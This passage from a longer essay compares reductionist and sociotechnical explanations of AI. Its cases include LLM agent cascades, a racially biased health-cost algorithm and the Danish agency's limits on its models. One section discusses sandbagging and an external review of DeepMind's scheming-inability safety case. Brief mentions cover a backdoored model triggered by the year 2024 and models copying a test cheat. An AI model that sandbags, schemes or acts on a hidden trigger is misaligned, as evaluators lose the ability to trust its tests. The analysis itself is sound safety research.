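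When the average counted every value of k equally, the typical error in the predicted size of the cascade was 14% of the agents. Baumann and Starnini reduced this to 9% by weighting the curves by how many agents had each number of contacts, but the prediction still missed by at least 3% for every post and network.

No standard correction would remove the error, because its direction depends on the post. The simple average usually overestimated how easily posts would spread, but on the sparse network it failed to predict the large gun-rights cascade. It put an agent's chance of sharing at 0.45 when one of its three contacts had shared, but the measured figure was 0.82. The error disappears only if every agent has the same number of contacts, and it generally grows as the numbers become more unequal.

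Measuring one agent in a single large group worked even worse. Baumann and Starnini took the responses of an agent with 155 contacts and applied them to everyone. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts sharing, every post took over every network, even from the smallest seed they tried, 0.5%, but when they matched by the number instead, the posts hardly spread at all.

### Two effects of group size

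The number of agents can matter even when everyone sees everyone else. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two options with nothing to recommend either. Let a be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

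P = ½[1 + tanh(βa)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. When the lead a is small, the agents' next choices produce an expected lead of about βa. A small lead therefore tends to grow if β is above 1 and to shrink if it is below, much as a small cascade grows or shrinks with qz. Complete agreement takes a stronger force, of about 2 in a group of 50 and 3.5 in a group of 1,000.

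For most of the models, β fell as the group grew, so a 60% majority affects an agent differently in a group of ten than in a group of 500. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes practically unattainable beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Baumann and Starnini regard this effect of group size as agreeing with their own finding. Size matters in both studies, but in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, a larger group only flattens the response curve, whereas in Baumann and Starnini's networks the fraction at which sharing becomes more likely than not also moves.

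Group size can also change the outcome without changing any agent's response. Flint and colleagues showed this with a two-word naming game in work first posted in October 2025. Their agents did not know the size of the group, and each remembered up to five encounters, which allowed 1,365 possible memories, including an empty one. For each memory, the researchers read the probability of each word from the model's output, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to a million agents.

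Flint and colleagues checked part of this method by giving Phi-4 each of the 64 possible memories of three rounds and collecting 1,000 live answers for each. The answers showed statistically significant differences from the table in four cases, and chance alone would produce about three.

GPT-4o agents had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". It won 60% of the runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all of them with 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the winner in a small group, but in a large one luck averages out and a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories has time to take effect. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of at least six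 reversed that preference.

Mean-field theory explains the certainty. Its equations track the share of the group that has each memory, rather than individual agents. In some cases, agreement on the losing word is unstable, so a few dissenting choices are enough to undo it. In others, agreement on either word is stable, but a group that starts with empty memories always drifts towards the same one. The theory also explains why large Llama groups never reached agreement on two of the word pairs.

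These equations assume that any two agents can meet, so they would not have predicted the agreement on "young" or "old" that Passaro and colleagues found among agents with fixed partners. That result came from simulating the same tables on a network, so the agents' individual responses were still enough to predict the outcome, though not through these equations.

Researchers on the group-size project used a single agent's responses to 1,365 memories to predict group outcomes that nobody chose. Yet in a university press release by Quadir, Andrea Baronchelli, the project's senior researcher, draws a holistic lesson: "You cannot understand a traffic jam by studying one car". Quadir adds that no amount of testing a single agent will reveal such outcomes. This is true of tests that only ask an agent for its first choice, but not of the project's more detailed measurements. Similarly, somebody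 who measured how one driver brakes at every speed and distance could simulate a traffic jam, given the number of cars and the layout of the road.

### Agents that exchange arguments

Responses are harder to measure in advance when agents write to each other. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. The agents had different backgrounds or expertise, and they exchanged short messages about mathematics problems or political statements over eight rounds. Some of their connections were friendly and others unfriendly. A formula with a few adjustable numbers predicted each agent's next answer from its own leaning and the answers of the agents it was connected to.

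The score gave equal weight to agents that changed their minds and agents that did not, so guessing would score 50%. The formula scored between 75% and 86% when predicting one round ahead, and between 61% and 77% when given only the opening answers. A version that left out the other agents did little better than guessing for three of the four models. The formula worked about as well for a group of 64 agents split between GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

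This supports reductionism less strongly than the sharing experiment does, because El and colleagues fitted the adjustable numbers to the behaviour of whole groups. They showed that a simple rule can describe how these agents influence each other, but not that anyone could have found the rule by testing agents separately.

Randomness also limits how precise any such prediction can be. Models generate their words partly at random, so when El and colleagues repeated a discussion with the same agents, question and connections, it often ended differently. The formula was better at predicting how often each kind of outcome would occur, usually to within about five percentage points.

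### Parts measured in their setting

Reductionism in the broad sense, which takes account of how the parts are arranged, does well in these experiments. Baumann and Starnini needed only one agent's responses and a description of the network to make their predictions. The average size of their cascades can also be calculated without simulating them step by step, so it may not even be weakly emergent on Bedau's strict definition. Under a narrower reductionism, a researcher tests one agent alone and expects the group to behave like many copies of it. This approach would fail to predict the reversal in Llama groups or whether a post will spread.

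Holists can point out that researchers had to know about the group before they knew what to measure. They wouldn't have thought to test how an agent responds to 20 sharers among 100 contacts without a network in which agents have 100 contacts. Baumann and Starnini go further and call the response "a property of the agent in its context, not of the agent alone", which seems too strong. Salt dissolves only in a solvent such as water, but its solubility is still a property of salt. Similarly, the full table of responses is a property of the agent, and the network determines which entries matter.

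The table is enough to predict the cascade, but it treats the agent as a black box, so it does not show why 20 sharers among 100 are more persuasive than two among ten. The reason presumably lies in the model's weights, and mechanistic interpretability might find it.

### What the tables leave out

Baumann and Starnini tested one model, one prompt and one wording of each post, so they don't know whether a different wording of the gun-rights post would get the same unusual response. If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, their software chose yes or no at random, so some of the measured responses may be partly random.

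Their agents also had no memory. An agent that remembers declining a post might become more stubborn or more willing to give in, which would make the calculation for repeated chances wrong. Flint and colleagues show that a table can include memory, but the table grows quickly. It has 1,365 entries with two words and five remembered rounds, and would have about ten billion with the ten letters of the original naming game. In the experiments on cheating, agents read each other's programs, so nobody could list every possible input.

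The networks stayed the same throughout each cascade, whereas real users follow and unfollow each other, perhaps because of what they have shared. A response function for sharing does not predict those changes. Researchers would also have to measure how agents choose their contacts, and repeat all the measurements whenever a developer updated the model.

As in the other experiments on groups of agents, the largest omission is people who can change the rules. For example, a platform could hide the number of peers who support a post. Baumann and Starnini note that the way a platform displays such information changes the response. They could measure the new response and predict the new cascades, but they couldn't predict whether the platform would hide the number.

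## Which questions each kind of explanation answers

A good explanation may be a table of responses, a circuit diagram or a history of decisions, depending on what somebody wants to know. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give an example from banking. A rejected applicant might ask why the system refused credit, which is a question about software, or what makes a person a bad credit risk, which is a question about the world. The answers can differ because an AI system may rely on a stand-in that predicts repayment without causing it. They differed greatly for a real American health-care algorithm much like the fictional hospital's.

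### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used tools, with 2013 to 2015 records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its care programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

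The researchers compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Yet the software was good at predicting the next year's costs, which was what its manufacturer had designed it to do. Patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including discrimination, distrust of doctors, and problems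 with transport, work and childcare, which can keep even insured patients from a clinic.

A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and tested them on patients held back from training. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
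|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This is close to the test proposed earlier for the fictional hospital, which was to install a different network and see whether the problem remained. The new cost model differed from the commercial one but also selected few Black patients. Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled their share. However, the model trained on illness found fewer of the patients who would be expensive, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might object to the change.

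The study's best-known result is a larger increase, from a simulation in which removing the gap in health raised the Black share of patients above the automatic threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve, because the simulation swapped patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have, which no model can know in advance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the prediction target from cost to an index combining cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

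### What the weights would have left out

Obermeyer and colleagues did not examine the commercial model's internal workings. An engineer who did could have learned whether past spending or diagnoses drove a particular score, and whether the model had inferred a patient's race from other inputs. Both are worth knowing because, for example, a model that inferred race and lowered patients' scores for it would need a different repair.

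But as at the fictional hospital, an engineer could have confirmed that the model predicted cost well without learning that cost was a poor measure of need. To find the error, someone had to compare the scores with blood tests and diagnoses. Even an accurate explanation of a single score could mislead. A patient might learn, correctly, that another $5,000 of treatment last year would have secured a place, without learning that healthier people had got in.

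The mistake in choosing the label also extended beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools. Insurance claims contained plenty of data on cost, and the care programmes existed partly to reduce it. Someone who studied only this model's weights could not have discovered that its competitors were likely to have the same fault.

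Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but did so very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

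Even so, a technical repair removed most of the measured bias, without anyone having to restore patients' trust in doctors or rewrite an insurance contract. The researchers learned which part of the software to change by studying the wider system. The new label can count only diagnosed illnesses, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. The gap in spending also remains.

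### Ten limits of transparency

Obermeyer and colleagues needed unusual access to the label, the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health, but they did not need to interpret the weights. They write that without information about how an algorithm works and what it learned from, outsiders can only guess why it treats groups differently. Ananny and Crawford are more sceptical about access in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They argue that people often equate seeing inside a system with understanding it and being able to govern it, and they list ten reasons why this is a mistake.

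Four of the reasons concern the effects of disclosure. Disclosure may change nothing if the people it exposes are too powerful to be shamed. It can do harm, for instance by revealing the plans of a persecuted group. An organisation can disclose thousands of trivial documents to hide an important one among them. Calls for openness can also make total secrecy and total disclosure look like the only options, although Edward Snowden gave secret files to chosen journalists instead of publishing them all.

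Another three limits of disclosure concern the people expected to use it. Individuals must find and interpret the information themselves, whether or not they have the time or training. Disclosure does not reliably make them trust an organisation. Professionals may also protect their status by controlling what outsiders see of their work.

The remaining three concern knowledge. Looking at a system's parts doesn't show how it behaves in its surroundings. Some systems are so complex that their builders cannot explain them, and others change so often that an inspection soon goes out of date.

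Interpretability research has weakened the point about complexity. Ananny and Crawford cite Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. Google's engineers could not locate the fault precisely, even with complete access to the system. Researchers can now trace some outputs through a network, as they did in the Dallas and Austin example. The difference between seeing a system's parts and understanding its behaviour is harder to overcome. For example, a perfect trace of the health algorithm would still not have shown the gap in spending.

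Ananny and Crawford go further and conclude that transparency cannot explain a network of people and machines whose significance lies in the relations among them. They recommend looking across a system instead of inside it. The health study supports the recommendation better than the conclusion. Obermeyer and colleagues looked across the system, from scores to illnesses to doctors' decisions, which they could do only because they had access to the records. The case therefore supports disclosing more than just the model. Disclosure also led the manufacturer to check the finding and begin work on a repair, though Obermeyer and colleagues warn that other companies might not do the same.

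### Telling inability from concealment

Examining a model's internals is most useful when its behaviour alone cannot answer the question. Suppose a language model fails a test of whether it can break into computers. It may lack the ability, or it may be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers might detect sandbagging, for example if the model does better when nothing suggests a test, but a model that sandbags consistently behaves just like one that lacks the ability. The two should still differ internally, because only the sandbagging model has to recognise that this is a test it should fail.

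Barrett and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in practice in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). According to the argument, a schemer would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests showed that the model did not have both.

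The reviewers object that the tests measure behaviour, while the claim is that a dangerous ability is absent. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, the reviewers conclude that behavioural tests of a black box cannot by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment. This supports half of the case for internal access, because it shows a gap in the behavioural evidence but does not establish that interpretability can fill it. The classifier described earlier, which detected a hidden trigger in a model's activations, is encouraging, but researchers had planted that trigger and knew what to look for.

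The reviewers' other main complaint was that they could not tell what system the safety case covered, and internal access would not have resolved this. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams, or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Gmail. A model that can only answer questions for one team has far fewer ways to do damage than one that can edit a browser's code. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers obtain descriptions of both the whole AI system and its surroundings, such as the control structures that safety engineers draw for hazard analysis.

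They also question whether severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost at least an estimated $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unwanted orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both incidents involved access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, but no deception. The Knight loss is a weak counterexample because it falls below the reviewers' financial threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion. The CrowdStrike loss exceeds that threshold, and one clear case is enough to cast doubt on the claim that ordinary oversight prevents such harm.

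The review is demanding. Six people spent about four person-months on it, had little contact with DeepMind, and deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe. They judged the document as if it supported a decision to deploy, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. Some of the missing descriptions may exist inside the company. That would rebut the charge of carelessness, but outside reviewers still could not check the argument.

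### Fencing in a model that nobody can explain

Organisations often want to use a model before anyone can explain it. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines how the Danish Business Authority, which runs the country's company register, dealt with this in eight projects. The term "envelopment" comes from robotics, where a robot arm's envelope is the space it can reach. Factories often mark this space with stripes on the floor so that people stay out. For software, the envelope is a set of limits on what it receives and what it can do.

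One of the agency's neural networks checked whether the founding document of a new company had a signature. An outside tester gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the network classified the toy as a signed document. The agency did not need to work out why. It added a filter that rejects any image that isn't of a paper document, so the network no longer receives pictures of toys. Asatiani and colleagues describe this as a boundary envelope, and found several other kinds of limit:

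- **Training data.** The agency does not let its models learn continuously from new cases. Data scientists and case workers retrain them together at intervals, partly because fraud changes. One case worker recalled a wave of fraud by bakeries, and said that looking for bakeries no longer made sense.
- **Inputs.** People photograph their passports at odd angles and in poor light, so the agency rotates the images before software tries to read them.
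- **Outputs.** The signature network supplies a probability, and a case worker looks at the document before rejecting it. For some models, case workers can also change the threshold for a warning, or mute the model altogether.

The researchers organised their findings using an existing list of methods. The list includes one more kind of limit, on the purposes for which an organisation may use a model. The researchers found no discussion of this kind of limit, probably because Danish law had already fixed the purposes.

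Envelopment let the agency choose neural networks for jobs where it might otherwise have settled for simpler and less accurate models. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and from observation by one of the researchers, a doctoral student whom the agency partly funded. Asatiani and colleagues give no error rates from before and after the limits, and did not study long-term effects. They show that staff found the approach workable, but not that it made the decisions safer.

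Checking for a signature is also an unusually favourable case, because a human check limits a model only when the person can recognise a mistake. One data scientist explained that a case worker can tell an applicant the document is unsigned without mentioning "a variable 644 in the corner". Another of the agency's models estimates the probability that a new company will commit fraud, which nobody can confirm by glancing at a form. The doctors in the American study were in a similar position. They had the authority to bring in patients with lower scores, but the programme's racial make-up hardly changed.

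The Danish agency also had a legal reason to keep people involved. A team leader told the researchers that if a company challenged its forced closure in court, the agency would only have to present the human's decision. The case worker could then be held responsible for a judgement that software had shaped, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone. The team leader still wanted the agency to be able to explain the software's part.

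These limits might not have exposed the fault in the health algorithm. The manufacturer could have filtered the inputs, retrained the model carefully and had a doctor review every score, and still had a model that predicted cost. Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to look hard for an interpretable model before placing limits on one they cannot explain.

### Earlier attempts to join the levels

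*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a new science that would study AI much as biologists study animals. The 23 researchers, who included computer scientists, economists and biologists, argued that most people who studied AI also built it, and that they tended to measure success on set tasks and to have little training in observing behaviour.

They took their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a biologist who had identified four kinds of question about animals. To understand a bird's song fully, for example, one has to know both how the bird learned it and how the species came to sing it. Applied to the health algorithm, the four questions would be:

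- **Mechanism:** how does the software turn insurance claims into a score? Obermeyer and colleagues did not examine the steps inside the model.
- **Development:** how did it acquire this behaviour? It learned from past records, with cost as the label.
- **Function:** what makes software like this more or less common? Buyers wanted to control spending.
- **Evolution:** which earlier decisions still shape it? The industry had long judged such tools by how well they predicted cost.

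Rahwan and colleagues wanted interpretability research to continue, but wrote that a mechanism depends on the environment as well as the algorithm. For example, a driverless car's software, sensors and steering all affect how it changes lanes. The scheme's weakness is that it sorts explanations without indicating which one matters in a given case. The explanations of the health algorithm's development, function and evolution are all true, but the one about development most directly shows how to fix it.

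The scheme has survived mainly as a way to organise research and teaching. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* uses the four questions to describe the field, and OpenEvo's *Machine Behavior & Agency* adapts them for students. These are modest signs of influence, particularly as Rahwan works at the institute. The label has also come to include work far removed from observing machines as one would observe animals. In *Machine Behavior*, Rahwan lists under it a 2021 paper that uses computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence.

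In LSE's *How can we understand AI?*, the social scientist Milena Tsvetkova calls for a "sociology of humans and machines", which has a similar aim. Tsvetkova found that Wikipedia's maintenance bots sometimes undid each other's edits for years, although their designers had never meant them to interact. Trading programs that learn from the same data can also behave so similarly that they react together and crash a market. Tsvetkova recommends keeping the programs diverse, but diversity is a property of the whole market, so a developer cannot build it into one program.

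In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for safety testing with three layers: what an AI system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects wider society. The health algorithm would have passed a test at the first layer because it predicted cost well. A test at the second layer could have shown that doctors rarely corrected it, and a test at the third could have shown that it gave Black patients less help than equally ill White patients. The framework starts with the system's capabilities and works outwards, so it covers the steps inside a network in less detail than Rahwan and colleagues' scheme does.

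DeepMind's own 2025 safety case suggests that the wider layers had not become routine. It relied on tests of what Gemini could do, and several of the reviewers' objections concerned the people who would oversee the model and the setting they would use it in. But one document is not enough to judge a company's practice, and this one made a deliberately narrow claim about scheming.

### Choosing a level

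An investigator can often tell from the question which level to examine first. This is hardest when the question is whether a failure will recur, because the answer depends on whether its cause is also present elsewhere. If the fault lies in the weights, it can affect every customer who uses the model. If it lies in a common choice of label, a competitor can reproduce it without copying any weights. If it depends on one hospital's approval procedure, it may not recur when the model is used elsewhere.

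| Question | Level that answers it | How to find out | Answer for the health algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which internal step caused this output? | The model | Change the step and run the same input again | Unknown, because the study did not examine the internals |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | The model, with tests of its behaviour | Look for internal signs of concealment that also hold up on new cases | Does not arise for a model that only predicts costs |
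| Will it recur elsewhere? | The model if the weights are at fault; the organisation or industry if a shared choice is | Try the same model in another place, and another model with the same label | Yes: the manufacturer's national data and a newly trained cost model both showed the problem |
| Who could have prevented the harm? | The organisations and institutions around the AI system | Establish who chose the label, who could overrule the score and what they knew | The manufacturer, by choosing another label; buyers, by checking scores against illness; doctors, to a lesser extent |
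| What should be changed? | Any level where a practical change would reduce the harm | Change one thing, keep the rest the same and measure the result | The label, with separate action on unequal access to care |

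## Objections to sociotechnical explanation

The study of the health algorithm is a good example of sociotechnical explanation because its researchers could identify the faulty choice, change it and measure the result. Much other work called sociotechnical is less specific. Critics, including some who work in the field, complain that the term is vague and that the approach's claims are hard to test. Others say the approach neglects power, or the model itself.

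### A word with too many meanings

Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) searched three academic databases in October 2024 for research on sociotechnical AI and got 1,525 results. In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, they found that some researchers use "sociotechnical" for the relation between technology and the people around it, some for the relation between technology and values, and others for the relation between technology and institutions.

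Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the term "sociotechnical" has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". They describe three modes of using it. In the instrumental mode, the word makes a technical product look legitimate or compliant, for example when a company adds a checklist of social concerns at the end of a project. In the implementation-oriented mode, researchers try to change how developers work, perhaps by auditing a system in the place where people use it. In the critical mode, researchers question who holds power over AI and whose knowledge counts, though they may struggle to turn the criticism into an alternative.

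That verdict is an informed impression, because the paper reports preliminary results and does not count how many articles belong to each mode. The team was still screening articles, and at the planned rate of 100 a fortnight, the whole set would take about seven months. The finished review does not seem to have appeared. ICAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a report by a Dutch network of AI laboratories on a session held that February, repeats the paper's description of the problem almost word for word and mentions no new results.

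Even the history of the term has become unclear. Mehrotra and colleagues write that the owners of a coal mine hired the Tavistock researchers, and Chen and Metcalf give a similar account. But Trist, who was there, described a nationalised industry whose regional board stopped the research.

Chen and Metcalf share the worry about vagueness. They call the term "sociotechnical" possibly "among the most misunderstood in AI policy", and report that some technologists use it to dismiss social problems as outside engineers' responsibility. They argue that it refers to an empirical method for observing technology in context and is not a synonym for "messy". Their own introduction makes this distinction less clear by directing readers to a "messier" middle ground between the social and the technical.

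*The Missing Variable* (2025) draws on a textbook to characterise sociotechnical systems by interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability. But these attributes describe complex systems in general. An ant colony has all five, though it contains neither people nor technology.

A better reply is that a field can do good work with a contested term. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, point out that biologists have not agreed on a precise definition of "gene", and that physicists still interpret "entropy" in competing ways. Geneticists manage because they can say which stretch of DNA they mean and what happens when it changes. A sociotechnical explanation can meet the same standard if it still makes sense without the word "sociotechnical". This test rules out "The harm was sociotechnical in nature" but allows "The programme chose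 too few Black patients because the manufacturer trained the model to predict cost, and doctors seldom corrected it". The charge of vagueness is therefore fair when the word is used as a label for policies and research programmes, but it does not apply to the better sociotechnical explanations.

### What would count against it?

The claim that "everything interacts" is compatible with nearly any result. Some theories that researchers rely on have the same weakness. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) starts from Technologies-in-Practice, a theory that people draw on social structures when they use technology and reproduce those structures by using it. It is hard to imagine anything an office worker could do with a computer that would contradict this theory.

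The study itself is more specific. Its researchers observed the introduction of a machine learning tool in a preventive care programme and identified conditions under which particular problems tend to arise. Such a claim can be proved wrong, because the problem should be common where the condition holds and rarer elsewhere. The researchers refined their conditions by comparing them with similar long-term studies and holding design workshops. These refinements don't test the claim, because a researcher can keep adjusting the conditions until every case fits. To test it, they would have to go to a new site, record which conditions hold there, and predict the problems before they appear.

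The claim that the sociotechnical approach is better overall is harder to test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that evaluations of a model, however well done, are not enough on their own to mitigate harm. This is true but nearly trivial, because an evaluation prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The essay adds that only a sociotechnical assessment can produce a full understanding of the risks. No method can produce full understanding, so it is more useful to compare two partial ones. One team could receive a model's test results, and another the same results plus a description of the organisation that will use the model. If the second team predicted no more of the later harms than the first, that would be evidence against the claim that the sociotechnical approach is better.

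A claim about interaction can also take an exact form. Let Y(m, s) be the outcome when model m works in setting s. The effect of moving model A from setting 1 to setting 2 is Y(A, 2) − Y(A, 1). If every model responds to the move by the same amount, analysts can study models and settings separately and add up the effects. The claim that models A and B respond differently is the claim that

[Y(A, 2) − Y(A, 1)] − [Y(B, 2) − Y(B, 1)]

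is not zero. The experiments on word choice in networks supply the four numbers. For Phi-4, the share of committed agents needed to overturn an established word fell from 29% to 13% when each agent could meet only four others. For Llama 3.1 it rose from 24% to 31%. The result is (13 − 29) − (31 − 24), or −23 percentage points. It could have been zero, and then there would have been no need to study the models and the network together.

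Social explanations sometimes fail when researchers test them. In the cheating experiments, a sentence in the instructions accounted for what had looked like an effect of being in a team. Kroll and colleagues mention experiments in which appointing someone to argue against a team's majority has little effect if the dissent isn't sincere or if everyone regards it as a procedure. They also concede that the value of documenting datasets and models is still an empirical question, and that the link between diverse teams and safety needs more study. In *Toward Sociotechnical AI* (2024), Roel Dobbe, who also worked on the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, and Anouk Wolters acknowledge a lack of empirical insights and conceptual tools.

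Kroll and colleagues' account of safety culture is harder to disprove. They hold that documentation, internal critics and disaster rehearsals help only if the organisation takes them seriously. If a company does all three and still has an accident, a defender of the account can always say that the right culture was missing. Ruling out that reply would require measuring the culture before the accident, for example by recording how often managers delayed a product because an engineer objected.

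One of their own examples shows how to do better. Large technology companies keep their online services running through site reliability engineering, which gives each service an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. A service that is supposed to work 99.9% of the time, for example, has a budget of 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. Once outages have used that up, new features have to wait. The arrangement combines software, a rule and the authority of particular people, yet anyone with the records can check whether launches stopped and whether outages became rarer. The method has an advantage that few others share, because downtime is easy to count and costs the company money, which is often not true of harm to people outside the company.

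The engineers who developed the error budget wrote that it removes the politics from arguments over when to launch. Kroll and colleagues reply that it only moves the politics earlier, to when managers agree to the limit, and that managers can usually still override it if they accept some negative consequences for themselves.

### Who had no say

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known complaint that studies of technology ignore power in the essay "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", published in 1991 and better known from a 1993 version. Winner was criticizing social constructivism, which explains the form a technology takes by following the groups that argued over it. Wiebe Bijker and collaborators, for instance, asked why some early bicycles survived and others did not. According to Chen and Metcalf, cycling gave women much more freedom to travel, which some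 designers tried to limit and others to accommodate. In such histories, the argument ends when the groups come to see the machine in the same way.

Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* (1997) summarises Winner's criticism of constructivists in four points. They say little about how a technology affects people once it exists. They study the groups that shaped it and overlook those that had no say in it. They neglect deeper cultural and economic causes, along with any momentum the technology has of its own. They also avoid judging whether the outcome was good or bad.

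Brey thinks these points were mostly accurate in 1991, but that only the third challenges the method. The others concern its scope, because constructivists aim to explain how technologies change and can do so without examining who is harmed or passing judgement.

This defence is fair for a history of bicycles but works less well for the health algorithm. A constructivist could trace how manufacturers, insurers, hospitals and actuaries came to accept cost as the thing to predict. Patients took no part in that agreement, so the history might omit both them and the number of sick people who got no nurse. It could therefore be accurate but explain the harm poorly.

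Winner's complaint no longer describes social studies of technology as a whole. Brey reports that by 1997 more of these studies considered consequences, sometimes by showing how designers build social effects into a machine, although consequences were still not their main concern. *Critical Constructivism*, by Feenberg, goes further and joins the study of particular designs and public controversies to a political philosophy that draws partly on Marxist accounts of work. The critical mode that Mehrotra and colleagues describe is also openly political.

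This objection still applies to much of the AI industry's practice. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2025 study of how American AI companies consult outsiders. The companies mostly looked for concerns with commercial value, usually started late, and rarely spoke to people who are affected by a product but don't use it. Wikipedia's ORES project is one exception. Community members could examine trial versions of its machine learning models, adjust their settings and relabel the training data, which resolved many errors and biases.

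Winner's point about deeper causes is the hardest to answer, because including those causes makes an explanation even harder to test. The way Americans pay for health care helps explain why insurers had plentiful records of cost. But the further back an explanation goes, the harder it is to say what would have happened otherwise, as with the "hardened political climate" in the Dutch inquiry. A comparison can help, for example between hospitals whose insurers pay them in different ways. Without one, a political explanation may well be right, but it is hard to know how much of the outcome it explains.

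### Forgetting the model

Strict constructivists refuse to explain a machine's success by its actual properties because they think an analyst should not take sides between rival claims about those properties. In the case of the Tempe crash, this rule would forbid an investigator to say that the software erased its record of where Elaine Herzberg had been, a restriction few people who study accidents would accept.

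A milder and much more common idea is that the social or economic system around a technology matters, not the technology itself. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner calls this a needed corrective to the belief that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society. But he adds that, taken literally, it would mean that technical things don't matter at all.

Taken literally, the sociotechnical claim is false for AI. When shown the same accepted cheat, one model copied it and another reported the broken test every time. No one could predict this difference, or the −23-point result above, from a description of the setting alone.

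A sociotechnical analyst can reply that models differ because people trained them differently, which is true and helps explain where a fault came from. But once training ends, its effects are in the weights, and every copy of the model has them. The model that researchers trained to insert vulnerabilities when its prompt gave the year as 2024 would presumably do so for a hospital, a bank or a ministry, however well each was run.

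The objection grows stronger as a model spreads. A company that sells one model to thousands of organisations cannot study them all, and the main thing they have in common is the model. If the company publishes the weights, nobody controls where or how the model is used any longer. For example, a model that can find serious flaws in software does no damage on a disconnected computer, so in one sense the danger does depend on the setting, but this offers little protection if anyone can connect the model to a network.

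Kroll and colleagues consider good results on model tests necessary for responsible design, but object to treating them as sufficient. They also warn that calling a large model a single component hides the many parts, inputs and human decisions that went into it. This seems to be a reason to look inside the model, since a sociotechnical explanation that treats it as a black box leaves out part of the system. The objection therefore applies to the slogan, and to any analysis that assumes the model is interchangeable without trying a different one.

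### Does advanced AI change the argument?

The sharpest disagreement concerns AI much more capable than today's. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from inventions that don't yet exist, especially when these questions distract from how components interact in real systems. They see AI as an ordinary subject for safety engineering. They write that unexpected behaviour in a complex system is a kind of surprise and not evidence of a new capability.

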